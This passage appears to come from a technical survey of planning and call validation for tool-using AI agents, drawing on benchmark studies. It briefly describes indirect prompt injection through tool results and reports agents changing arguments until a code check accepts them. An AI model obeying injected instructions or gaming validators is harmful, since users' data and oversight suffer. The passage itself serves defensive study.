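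The results differ mainly because the tasks differ. On HotpotQA or ParallelQA, a planner can tell from the question which searches it needs, but on AppWorld it often can't know what is in the user's apps until it looks. A developer might therefore let the agent explore with read-only tools, then have it write a plan before it changes anything. All of these comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier as planners. A stronger planner may foresee more, but it would still have to look up data such as the contents of an inbox.

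### Choosing a plan that helps

People and software can judge a written plan before the agent acts. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) points out that a system can check a plan, estimate its cost or ask a supervisor to approve it before any call has side effects. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) has a planning mode, and it starts work with full access to its tools only after the user approves the plan. The user can return to planning if the results are unexpected.

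Having people approve a plan does little good if they can't recognize a good one. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, using 126 participants and 300 questions, some on mathematics and some on trivia that required several facts. Language models wrote two plans for each question. Participants first picked the plan they expected to help them more. They then got one of the two at random, saw its steps one at a time, and tried to answer within three minutes using a calculator or web search. The researchers measured each plan's helpfulness by its users' accuracy and speed, adjusted for their skill.

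The plans helped compared with having no plan, but people's preferences were barely better than chance at predicting which of two plans would help more. Neither a GPT-4o agent's success with the same plans nor the ratings of models trained to predict human preferences did any better. Each of these predictors picked the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants tended to prefer short plans and plans that repeated words from the question, but neither feature predicted helpfulness. They did about as well with the plans they had rejected as with those they had chosen.

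These participants carried out the plans themselves, so the experiment doesn't directly test how well people choose plans for an agent. Someone who approves a coding agent's plan may also be an expert looking for a specific danger, such as a deleted file, rather than comparing two reasonable options. Still, a clear and brief plan may not be a good one. When Balepur and colleagues studied 100 failures by people and agents with unhelpful plans, they often found valid steps that had been carried out badly. Whether an agent follows its plan is a separate question.

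### What a fixed plan protects

Del Rosario and colleagues consider security the main reason to fix a plan in advance. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read through a tool. A ReAct agent reads this text before it chooses its next call, so it may follow them. If the plan already exists, an instruction hidden in the airline's status report can't add a step that sends the user's messages to a stranger. The instruction can still corrupt the values that pass between steps. A false landing time would send the car at the wrong hour or select the wrong branch, and in the guide's example, an agent emails a poisoned report to the chief executive. Replanning weakens the protection because the planner reads the results before it writes new steps. An executor with its own ReAct loop is vulnerable within each step, so Del Rosario and colleagues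 recommend giving it only the tools for that step. They also advise developers to treat every tool result as untrusted and to require a person's approval before any irreversible action.

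## Checking arguments and plans before they run

Validation means checking a call or plan before it runs. The least demanding checks cover only the form of a call. More demanding ones cover its values, its timing and whether it would do what the user wants.

To see what each check can catch, suppose the agent in the flight example has found that the plane will land at 20:25 but misreads the rest of the request. It should move the pickup to 20:55, half an hour after landing. Instead, it adds half an hour to the old pickup time, 18:30, and writes `reschedule_pickup(pickup_id="P-482", new_time="19:00")`, which would send the car 85 minutes before the plane lands.

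| Check | What it covers | The 19:00 call | A faulty call it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Tool name, required arguments, types | Passes | `new_time` is missing |
| Values | Whether each value is possible and has a source | Passes, because 18:30 and the half hour both come from the user | The time is 25:10, or the pickup is P-428 |
| Preconditions | Whether the necessary earlier steps have happened | Passes, because the agent has checked the flight and found a long delay | The agent makes the call before it checks the flight |
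| Plan | Whether the steps exist, connect and reach the goal | Passes | The plan contains no flight check |
| Second model | Whether the call fits the request | Probably fails | The agent moves the pickup when the user only asked about the flight |

A developer could also stop this call with one line of code that rejects any pickup before the landing, but only if they think of that rule beforehand.

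### The form of a call

The schema validator in *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) checks that the tool exists, that the argument names match and none are missing, and that every value has the right type.

Constrained decoding enforces the same rules while the model writes. At each token, software works out the set V of tokens that could still lead to a valid call and rules out the rest. After the text x, the model then picks a token t from V with probability

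p(t | x) / Σ p(v | x), summed over all v in V.

With constrained decoding, a finished call always fits the schema, whereas a validator can only reject a malformed call and make the model try again. A poor implementation can still make the arguments worse, which probably explains why Qi's constrained version performed worse than the two-line form.

The guarantee can also hide missing information. If the user gave no flight date, an unconstrained model may leave out `date`, and the call will fail validation. A constrained model that has started the call has to fill in some date, because the schema requires one.

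In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested form checks on 9,930 shell commands for 482 real programs. By design, exactly half of the invalid commands had a syntax error or named a program that did not exist, and checking for these two faults caught all of them with no false alarms. The other half used options that the program did not have. Comparing each option with the program's help text raised the share of invalid commands caught to 95.8%, but also rejected 10% of valid commands. All of these false alarms involved real options that the software had failed to extract from the help text. Ignoring the most ambiguous kind of option cut false alarms to 7% of valid commands without missing any more errors.

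### Where the values came from

Code can easily reject an impossible date. It can also check where a value came from, which is called a provenance check. For example, rejecting a pickup number that appears in neither the user's messages nor an earlier tool result would catch many invented identifiers. The procedure in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) looks for an exact match in the user's input, then in earlier tool results, and then for a known transformation of either. If all three searches fail, it treats sensitive arguments as untrusted and has a model classify the rest.

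The transformations cause most of the difficulty. In *CAST* (2026), the instructions for a checking model allow only values that appear word for word in the context. That rule would reject the correct time, 20:55, because it does not appear there. It would also reject 2026-12-12 if the user had written "12 December 2026".

Language models make a similar mistake even without such a strict rule. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as judges of proposed arguments. The judges accepted correct values that were schema defaults, and so appeared nowhere in the conversation, 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values they could see. The gap was 56 to 81 points when a correct value came from part of a tool result that the judge did not receive. The judges were small or medium-sized models, and the five that write text had thinking turned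 off, so a frontier model that reasons might do better.

A judge can even score a wrong value above the correct one when only the wrong one is in view. In a controlled test, Ma and colleagues moved the source of the correct value out of view and left a wrong alternative in view. The chance that a judge scored the correct value higher fell from at least 92% to between 40% and 49%, which is worse than guessing. In another test, they gave four judges passages from the history that contained a wrong proposed value. Three of the judges accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values, while the largest judge accepted two.

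A judge that checks a parameter plan may simply agree with it, because the agent picks the source it writes next to each value, and that source will nearly always seem to support the value. To avoid this, Ma and colleagues have a separate model read the full history without the proposed value and write down what the value should be. With that reference, the judges in the controlled test ranked the correct value higher at least 98% of the time.

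Software can also check an argument against its source if the agent records the source precisely. *SAP* (2026), a method for making training data, labels each argument as coming from the initial state, an earlier tool result, an earlier user message, the model or a fallback. For a tool result, the label includes the turn and the field, so a program could compare the argument with the value in that field. For 20:55, the label would also need to include the operation, "plus 30 minutes". The 19:00 call would still pass this check, since its sources are real and its arithmetic is right.

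### Preconditions and tool contracts

A precondition is something that must be true for a call to make sense. For coding agents, many preconditions are facts about files and packages that software can look up. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found calls that assumed a nonexistent file, module or similar item in 44% of 4,398 agent runs. When the agents recovered, they typically needed three more steps and 22,400 tokens.

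Their tool extracts such assumptions from each proposed action and checks them without running it. If the check is inconclusive, the tool allows the action. On 2,508 actions from failed runs, it caught 72% of the faulty ones, and 94% of its warnings were right. The best of three language-model judges caught 54%, with 69% of its warnings right. The check took a median of 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 15 to 18 seconds for the judges. However, the judges received only a summary of the code repository, while the tool could search all of it, so the result shows the value of file access more than a weakness in the judges' reasoning.

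Agents corrected at least 95% of the calls that the tool flagged. In live runs on 79 tasks, the tool cut the agents' time by 16% and their tokens by 12%, but they solved no more tasks than without it. Most of the flagged calls would have produced an error message anyway, so the check mainly saved agents the work of recovering from errors.

Business tools rarely come with a list of preconditions. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, had language models write one for each tool, as part of a contract. A contract contains the facts a tool requires, the facts it produces, a risk label and optionally a cost. For the pickup, it might look like this:

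```
Tool:     reschedule_pickup
Requires: pickup_id, estimated_landing
Produces: pickup_rescheduled
Risk:     high
```

The model writes each tool's contract from the tool's name, description, schema and documentation. Software then translates the contract's wording into a fixed vocabulary and rejects invalid entries. The model can also use execution traces, which list the facts known before and after each past call. Any fact that appears only after a call is an effect of the tool. At each step, before the agent writes a call, a filter uses the contracts to show the agent only the tools it needs next.

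Babu and Iyer tested the contracts on 283 steps with known correct solutions. Contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation or schemas exposed the correct next tool in 84.1% of steps, a wrong tool in about 8%, and no tool in another 8%. With traces, the contracts exposed the correct tool in every step. Documentation tended to be vague about tools' effects. For instance, models inferred that a calendar search returned a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of one event.

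The perfect score with traces is less impressive because most of the traces came from the benchmark's own correct solutions, so the models had probably already been given the transitions that the test required.

In full runs on 102 tasks, four models completed 77.5% with all 100 tools visible, 98.0% with learned contracts and 99.0% with handwritten ones. The filter left exactly one tool visible at each step, so the agent didn't have to choose between tools. Premature calls were rare even without the filter, and nearly all the improvement came from fewer calls to the wrong tool. The tools were synthetic and their results simulated, so the evaluation does not cover changing interfaces, permission errors or irreversible mistakes. The contracts don't check argument values.

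Some preconditions depend on the user's approval, and an agent could claim approval it never received. *LEANGUARD* (2026) therefore takes the facts for its checks from the application's own records. It ties each confirmation to one exact proposal and lets the agent use that confirmation only once. Song and colleagues also moved rule checks from the agent into its environment, one of several changes that together raised success rates by 6.7% to 12.5% on average.

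### Checking a whole plan

Contracts can also support a check of a full plan, using a method from classical planning software. The check starts with the set S₀ of facts in the user's request. Step i may run only if the facts it requires, R_i, are all in S_(i−1). It then adds its effects, E_i:

S_i = S_(i−1) ∪ E_i.

The plan is complete if the goal is in the final set. In the flight example, S₀ contains the flight number, the date and the pickup number. A plan that starts with `reschedule_pickup` fails because the estimated landing time isn't in S₀. Adding `check_flight_status` as the first step fixes the plan.

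Simple code can check that every tool name exists and that each placeholder refers to an earlier step. It can also catch mismatched types, such as when one step returns a date and time but the next accepts only a time. Wei and colleagues built part of such a check into training by penalizing cycles and unconnected steps. If a plan has branches, the code has to check each one separately.

A plan check can't cover values that tools haven't returned yet, so the agent still needs to check individual calls. Most published measurements are of these per-call checks, so the benefit of plan checks is harder to estimate.

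### Review by a model

A check that sees only the call will miss some errors however clever it is. The call to confirm pickup P-482 looks the same whether or not the agent has checked the flight. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, put a number on this limit. Let p(H, A) be the probability that call A is right after history H. Without the history, the lowest possible expected squared error rises by

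E[Var(p(H, A) | A)].

If half of all such confirmations follow a proper flight check and half don't, p is either 1 or 0 and its variance is 0.25. Always answering "50%" would give the same error.

Kang and colleagues therefore gave a second copy of the agent's model the whole conversation, the company's policy and a checklist. This copy reviewed every call that would change data, and could block the call and explain why. They tested this on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench and compared it with ToolGuard, which uses code to check only the call's arguments. The table gives pass^4, the share of tasks solved in all four attempts.

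| Model | No check | Code that checks arguments | Second copy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The code made two of the three agents worse because it blocked legitimate changes. For GPT 5.4 and Gemini, all of the second copy's gain came from tasks where the agent should refuse. The retail and telecom tasks were tested only with GPT 5.4, and the review added one solved task out of 114 in each set, so the airline result may not carry over to other businesses.

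The researchers also had GPT 5.4 review its own calls with the same policy and checklist. This raised pass^4 from 46% to 50%, compared with 58% for the separate reviewer. The gap between the two reviews is only four tasks, but it fits earlier evidence, cited in *Bounded Loops* (2026), that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside feedback. The recheck at the end of the seven-step template has the same weakness. Training may help. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, training models to plan, check for safety and then act or refuse cut harmful actions by up to half.

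An outside reviewer can also lower success on some tasks. In *Reinforced Agent*, Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) added a GPT-4o reviewer to a GPT-4o agent and raised average success on τ²-bench from 48.7% to 55.8%. All of the gain came from the telecom tasks, where success rose from 41.2% to 64.0%, while the airline and retail scores fell slightly.

Reviewers also miss many wrong values. In *Gecko* (2026), a helper model compared arguments with the task and the tool's description, and detected 60% to 70% of semantic errors in simple single calls. A reviewer might therefore miss the 19:00 call too.

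### Asking the user before data changes

Moving the wrong pickup might do more harm than looking up a flight twice, so *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) concentrates its safeguards on steps that change data. These made up only 14% to 18% of steps on τ-bench, but each one added or left out, compared with a successful run, cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and domain. For steps that only read data, the reduction was 1% to 19%.

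This contrast comes partly from how the benchmark is scored. τ-bench checks the final state of the database, so an unwanted change usually fails the task, while an unnecessary lookup can't alter that state. Focusing on data changes still makes sense, because real businesses also care about the state of their databases.

Before such a step, SABER reminds the agent of the relevant rules and has it describe the change in plain language for the user to confirm. It also trims old material from the context. Cuadron and colleagues corrected errors in the τ-bench tasks and reported these success rates without and with SABER:

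| Model | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 58.5% → 78.2% | 66.9% → 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% → 82.0% | 81.4% → 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% → 80.3% | 82.3% → 81.0% |

Qwen gained the most, and Claude lost slightly on the retail tasks. In a separate test with Qwen on the airline tasks, the reminder and the confirmation each added about 10 points, and together they added about 20. On the retail tasks, using either one alone worked slightly better than using both.

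The confirmations came from a simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 4, who had instructions about the goal and presumably read every message, whereas a hurried person may approve anything. The wording of the request also matters. "Move pickup P-482 to 19:00?" sounds reasonable, but the user is much more likely to notice the mistake if the message adds that the flight lands at 20:25.

### After a rejection

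If a call is malformed, the agent should get an error message and try again. If it skipped a necessary lookup, it should do the lookup. If a value has no source, it should ask the user, and if a rule forbids the action, it should stop.

A useful error message explains what to fix. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes SPARC, a component that combines schema rules with language-model judges and returns the problem, the evidence and a suggested correction. With GPT-4o on τ-bench's airline tasks, SPARC raised single-attempt success only from 47.0% to 48.5%, and pass^4 from 26% to 30%. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports larger effects against attacks. Its guard and feedback cut harmful calls by 65% on average and increased legitimate task completion by about 10% under prompt injection.

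Error messages with fixed wording can lead an agent to get around the check. In Kang and colleagues' tests, ToolGuard's messages led to blind retries, and the researchers think agents changed the arguments until the code accepted them. On tasks that required a data change, 14.7% of the changes Claude Sonnet 4.6 made with no check came after it had skipped a necessary lookup. The share was 35.5% with ToolGuard and 4.2% with the second model's specific explanations.

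Retries also need a limit, because the reviewer may be wrong. Ta and colleagues' reviewer sometimes flagged missing results for calls that had not run yet. This caused unnecessary rounds of review in 23% of cases, and an explicit instruction cut that to 8%. Retrying after a timeout is also risky, because the first call may have succeeded. *LEANGUARD* records each approved call before it runs, which prevents the agent from repeating a one-time operation while its outcome is unknown.

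### When a check pays

Whether a check is worth having depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a check catches 80% of wrong calls and rejects 2% of right ones. For 1,000 calls, the results would be:

| | 5% of calls are wrong | 0.5% of calls are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calls stopped | 40 | 4 |
| Wrong calls let through | 10 | 1 |
| Right calls rejected | 19 | About 20 |

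Let e be the error rate, c the catch rate and f the false-rejection rate. If a wrong call costs L, a false rejection costs r and each check costs k, the check pays when

e × c × L > (1 − e) × f × r + k.

This assumes that the agent corrects every wrong call the check stops. Ignoring k, the check is worthwhile at a 5% error rate if a wrong call does more than about half as much harm as a false rejection. At 0.5%, a wrong call has to do about five times as much harm as a false rejection. A wrong lookup and a false rejection may each add one extra step, so checking lookups stops being worthwhile as models improve. Sending a car at the wrong hour does far more harm than a retry, so checking that call is still worthwhile.

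The calculation also shows why a reviewer's ratio of corrections to new errors can mislead. Ta and colleagues report that an o3-mini reviewer corrected 36.8% of the agent's errors and made 11.7% of its correct responses wrong, which they call a benefit-to-risk ratio of about 3 to 1. Their agent was right on 91% of single calls. At that accuracy, a reviewer with those rates would correct about three responses in 100 and make about 11 wrong. But accuracy with this reviewer was 91.8%, so the two rates must measure something else.

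### Valid calls with the wrong effect

A call can pass every formal check and still do the wrong thing. In an extreme case from Althoubi's experiments on code edits, edits that replaced lines by number silently corrupted 99.1% of files after the files had shifted by one line. The edits were valid but overwrote the wrong code. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never silently corrupted a file when ambiguous matches were refused, because they failed if the text wasn't where the agent expected it.

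The same idea could make the pickup tool safer. Suppose the user has two bookings and gives the number of the wrong one. The booking number is real and comes from the user, so even a second model that reads the whole conversation may approve the call. If `reschedule_pickup` also required the flight number, the booking system could compare it with the one on file and reject the call if they differ.

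## Whether agents carry out the plans they state

Approving or checking a plan does little good if the agent then does something else. Suppose the agent in the flight example writes that it will check flight XY123 and then settle the pickup. A user who approves this plan expects the agent to check the flight, but neither the user's approval nor a software check that the plan is complete ensures that the agent will do so.

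Asking whether an agent follows its plan can mean asking whether its actions match the plan, whether the plan caused those actions, or whether following the plan helped. These questions can have different answers. If an agent plans to check the flight before confirming the pickup and then does so, its actions match the plan, but it might have done the same without one. If the plan is to confirm the pickup first, an agent that follows it will do worse than one that ignores it.

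### Plans handed to a ReAct loop

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured plan adherence, the degree to which actions match the stated plan. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B on 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two sets of website tasks, 1,341 from Mind2Web and 204 from WebArena. Each model worked under three conditions:

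- an ordinary ReAct loop with no written plan
- the same loop with a plan in its context, which the model had written beforehand
- Planning-as-Routing, in which the model names a type of plan and ordinary code passes the task to a program built to execute that type

Planning-as-Routing has four types of plan.

| Type | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Predefined | Follows a complete list of steps without changing it |
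| Sequential | Carries out one step, looks at the result and revises the rest if necessary |
| Hierarchical | Splits the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers |
| Search | Runs up to four competing plans, each from a fresh start, and has a judge model pick the best run |

In the ReAct loop, nothing forces the agent to follow its plan. To see whether it did, the researchers used a rule-based program that searched the agent's actions for each planned step. The plan counted as carried out only if every step the program could score appeared in the planned order, though the agent could take other actions in between. In one example, the plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent had to visit two countertops to find the mug and then did the rest in order, so the plan counted as carried out.

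The table shows how often agents in the ReAct loop carried out their plans. Each cell gives the lowest and highest rate among the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
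| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench Verified. The paper's text also gives higher WebArena rates than its table.

Longer plans have more steps to miss, so the rates would fall even if agents were equally likely to carry out every step. That assumption gives a rough way to predict the rate for plans of six to seven steps from the average for plans of four to five. The predictions are close to the measured averages on Mind2Web (19% predicted, 21% measured), SWE-bench Verified (10% and 11%) and WebArena (53% for both). The exception is ALFWorld, where the measured average is 12% and the prediction is 28%. On most of these benchmarks, agents seem to skip steps at about the same rate in long plans as in shorter ones.

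The measure also counts an agent as breaking its plan when it makes a sensible revision. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek labeled at least 107 of its 134 plans sequential, a type that by definition lets the agent revise later steps as it learns more. Two annotators who judged 100 ALFWorld runs gave the same verdict on 71. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35 between the two annotators, and 0.31 and 0.34 between the program and each annotator. The low rates of plan-following are good evidence that agents often depart from their written steps, but many individual verdicts are debatable.

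### Programs that enforce the plan

Oota and colleagues report large gains when a program enforces the plan's structure. With DeepSeek, the success rate on ALFWorld nearly doubled, from 48% to 92%, while on SWE-bench Verified it went up by eight points, to 44%. These figures compare the ReAct loop that had a plan with whichever type of plan did best on each benchmark. The full DeepSeek results better indicate where the gains came from.

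| Method | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| ReAct with a plan in its context | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Predefined plan, enforced | 55.6% | 37.2% |
| Sequential plan, enforced | 63.3% | 39.5% |
| Hierarchical plan, enforced | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Search | 91.8% | 40.0% |
| Three ReAct runs without a plan, best one picked by the judge | 52.6% | 41.0% |
| Type of plan chosen by the model | 72.1% | 41.5% |

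The predefined plan most directly tests the effect of making an agent do what it wrote, and it added about eight points on ALFWorld and one on SWE-bench Verified. Programs that also split up the task or tried it several ways produced larger gains.

Extra attempts explain part of Search's success. It ran an average of 3.3 plans per task on ALFWorld, so the researchers also ran the plain ReAct agent three times and let the same judge choose among the runs. For DeepSeek, this gained about nine of the 48 points between plain ReAct and Search. For Qwen, it closed half of the gap, raising success from 53.5% to 66.4%, compared with 79.6% for Search. On SWE-bench Verified, three unplanned runs slightly beat Search for both models. Search also requires resetting the environment between attempts, which rules it out for many real tasks, such as rescheduling a car.

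The hierarchical program made only one attempt at each task, but it generally called the model more often and used more tokens than the ReAct loops. Oota and colleagues argue that the amount of computation can't explain the results, since Search used fewer tokens than the hierarchical program on ALFWorld and still did better. This argument is weak because they didn't test how well a ReAct agent would do in one longer attempt with the same number of model calls. On SWE-bench Verified, three ReAct runs without a plan recovered five of the eight points that the hierarchical program gained over ReAct with a plan, so extra computation of some kind may account for much of the gain there.

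The hierarchical program also succeeded without finishing its plans. In a single set of runs on SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 steps, and the agent completed two of them, yet this was the most successful method. Dividing the work into subgoals may have helped even when most of them went unfinished.

Better-looking plans didn't lead to more success. A judge model scored plans from 0 to 3. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's plans averaged 2.84 for its ReAct loop and 2.53 for Search. Within each method, the correlation between a plan's score and task success was never above 0.18. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a correlation, but the result fits Balepur and colleagues' finding that people can't tell which plans will help.

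Models were also bad at choosing a type of plan. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model's own choices did worse than using the best single type for every task. To test whether the choices were related to the task, the researchers calculated how well each model would have done if its choices had been shuffled among the tasks. DeepSeek's expected score on ALFWorld was 74.5% with shuffled choices, slightly above the 72.1% it achieved. None of the ten combinations tested this way did reliably better than the shuffled version.

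Letting DeepSeek think before it chose a type lowered its ALFWorld score to 65.6%. Adding eight examples of tasks paired with suitable types raised the score to 81.2%, still well below the score for Search. A developer would do better to test the types on sample tasks and pick one to use throughout than to let these models choose each time.

### Plans written by the developer

Many coding agents get their plan from the developer in their standing instructions. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) varied that plan in *From Plan to Action* and observed the effects. They collected 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source agent that repairs code, powered by GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small. Most of the runs were on 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code (N), write a test that reproduces the bug (R), patch the code (P) and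 validate the patch with tests (V).

Their compliance score combines three numbers, each between 0 and 1:

- Phase compliance (PPC) is the share of planned phases that appear in the run.
- Order compliance (POC) is the share of planned phases whose first appearances are in the right order.
- Phase fidelity (PPF) is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together, so it falls when the agent does things outside the plan.

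The overall score is their geometric mean:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3).

In one of the paper's examples, the agent spent steps 1 to 4 trying to reproduce the bug before looking at the code. It read the code in steps 5 to 7, edited it in step 8 and started validating the patch in step 10. All four phases appear, so PPC is 1, and nothing outside the plan appears, so PPF is also 1. N, R, P and V first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing sequence is 1, 8, 10, which covers three of the four phases, so POC is 0.75. The overall score is 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91.

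That is a high score for a run that started in the wrong place and failed to fix the bug. Another failed run patched the code right after reading it and submitted the patch without a test. It scores about 0.63 by the same formula, despite leaving out half the plan. The score is useful for comparing agents, but a high value doesn't mean a run went well.

Successful runs followed the standard plan significantly more closely than failed ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other two models. GPT-5 mini's failed runs if anything followed the plan more closely than its successful ones, because the model often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. Comparing runs under the same plan is therefore a poor test of whether following it helps, and changing the plan is a better one. The table covers three of the models.

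| Change to the plan | Effect on tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No plan | Slightly fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, clearly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Reproduction left out | Fewer for all three |
| Validation left out | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests run at the start and end | Fewer for DeepSeek-V3, little change for the others |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change |
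| Reproduction moved after the patch | Somewhat fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, no real change for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | More for all three |

DeepSeek-R1 also solved more tasks with reminders, but its performance dropped sharply under several of the altered plans because it wrote its tool calls as plain text, which the software couldn't execute. This error, which had little to do with planning, occurred in 349 tasks when the plan left out reproduction and in 413 when the plan only added a summary at the end.

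Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. This is plausible for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small. Without a plan, both followed a workflow close to the standard one. When the plan left out only the reproduction test, they wrote such tests less often than with no plan, apparently treating the omission as a hint to skip them. This drop is also good evidence that the plan influenced what they did.

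Devstral-small followed the standard order almost perfectly, but when the plan told it to write the reproduction test after the patch, it still tended to write the test first. Much of its apparent compliance therefore came from its default order of work rather than from the plan. The DeepSeek models often skipped parts of the standard plan, but their performance fell the most when it was removed, so a plan can evidently help an agent that doesn't follow it closely.

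Following the plan sometimes did harm. Each model solved 11 to 34 tasks without a plan that it had failed with one, though only 4 to 16 of these remained after the researchers excluded tasks whose results varied across repeated runs. In these cases, the agent had typically written a faulty reproduction test, as the plan required, and then kept changing its patch to satisfy the test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote the right patch. The researchers warn that the agent may have remembered the solution from training.

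All four models solved more tasks with the reminders, but compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three. The reminders may therefore have helped in a way their designers didn't intend. The researchers think reminders stop agents from drifting into side issues, such as exploring unrelated directories, which could help an agent even if it carries out no more of the planned phases.

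All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the benchmark probably overlaps with their training data. The researchers repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with less overlap, and compliance was 13% lower on average. That comparison uses only 31 tasks because the models could solve few of the others.

### When removing a plan seems to change nothing

Deleting an agent's plan can be a misleading test of whether the plan matters. Li, Ning and Kong (2026) explain in *The Default Trap* that if the agent would have done what the plan says anyway, deleting the plan changes nothing, even if the agent would have followed a different plan.

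They chose tasks in which an agent has to look up two things, A and B, and can start with either. These could be two of a customer's orders, for example. For each task, they wrote two plans that were identical except that one gave priority to A and the other to B. They then ran the agent with each plan and without a plan, and recorded what it looked up first. Their main experiment used GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini on 160 retail, airline and office tasks.

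On the retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first in 90.89% of runs with the A plan, 84.90% with no plan and 0.26% with the B plan. Let p(A | plan) be the probability of looking up A first. The effect of switching plans splits into two parts:

p(A | A plan) − p(A | B plan) = [p(A | A plan) − p(A | no plan)] + [p(A | no plan) − p(A | B plan)].

With the retail figures, in percentage points, this gives

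90.63 = 5.99 + 84.64.

Someone who tested only the A plan by deleting it would see a change of six points and might conclude that the agent hardly reads its plans. But switching to the B plan changes the agent's choice by almost 91 points. The identity would hold for any numbers, but here it shows that deletion has a small effect because the agent's default already favored A.

An agent's default choice can depend on the order in which records are listed. In a follow-up, the researchers reversed the list of orders or reservations that the agent received and changed nothing else. Without a plan, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of starting with A on the retail tasks fell from 96.7% to zero, which suggests that it took the first record listed. The measured effect of deleting the A plan therefore rose from 3.3 points to 100. Switching between the plans had an effect of at least 96.7 points with either list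 order for all three models in the follow-up, including Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Devstral-small lost little performance when Liu and colleagues deleted its plan. This alone didn't show whether the agent had been following the plan, but their test with a reordered plan showed that it was following its own habits. When a deletion test is unclear, testing the agent with a different plan is therefore safer than assuming that it follows the one it stated.

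These strong effects are compatible with the low rates that Oota and colleagues found. *The Default Trap* measures one early choice with the instruction still in view, and a single sentence naming the priority was enough to produce a similar effect on the retail and airline tasks. Oota and colleagues required the agent to carry out every step of a longer plan, and an agent may well follow the first step but miss a later one.

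Following a plan did not consistently make agents more successful. Across 1,080 complete runs on 40 tasks, the difference in success rate between having a plan and having none ranged from −19.4 to +8.3 percentage points. Both extremes come from a set of only 12 office tasks, where Gemini fell from 100% without a plan to 80.6% with the B plan, and GPT-5.4 mini rose from 75% to 83.3% with either plan. On the retail and airline tasks, every confidence interval for the difference included or touched zero. Gemini also used about 50% more tokens on the airline tasks with a plan than without one.

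There was little reason to expect a gain, because the researchers deliberately chose lookups that could be done in either order. The result shows that agents can follow a plan without performing better for it, but it doesn't show that a plan with useful content would fail to help.

### Written reasoning and the next call

Besides departing from a plan of many steps, an agent may depart from the few lines it writes just before a tool call. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) sorts these mismatches into four kinds: the agent calls a different tool from the one it announced, calls the right tool with different values, never makes the announced call, or makes a call it never announced. The flight agent would show the second kind if it wrote that it would move the pickup to 20:55 and then sent 20:45. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) warns that even one mismatch between a thought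 and an action can make a coding agent fail or raise its costs.

Agents seem to rarely contradict a decision they have stated clearly. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner play poker. Each model reasoned, wrote a line such as "DECISION: call" and then gave its move as JSON. The move contradicted the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.8% for Gemini and 1.4% for DeepSeek, although DeepSeek wrote the line in only 62% of its responses.

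When Wang ignored the decision line and had software extract the decision from the free-form reasoning, the apparent mismatch rose to 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. Most of this was measurement error, because the software often picked the wrong move when a player mentioned two, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger." A monitor that reads an agent's free-form reasoning could make the same mistake, which is a practical reason to have agents state their decision in a separate field.

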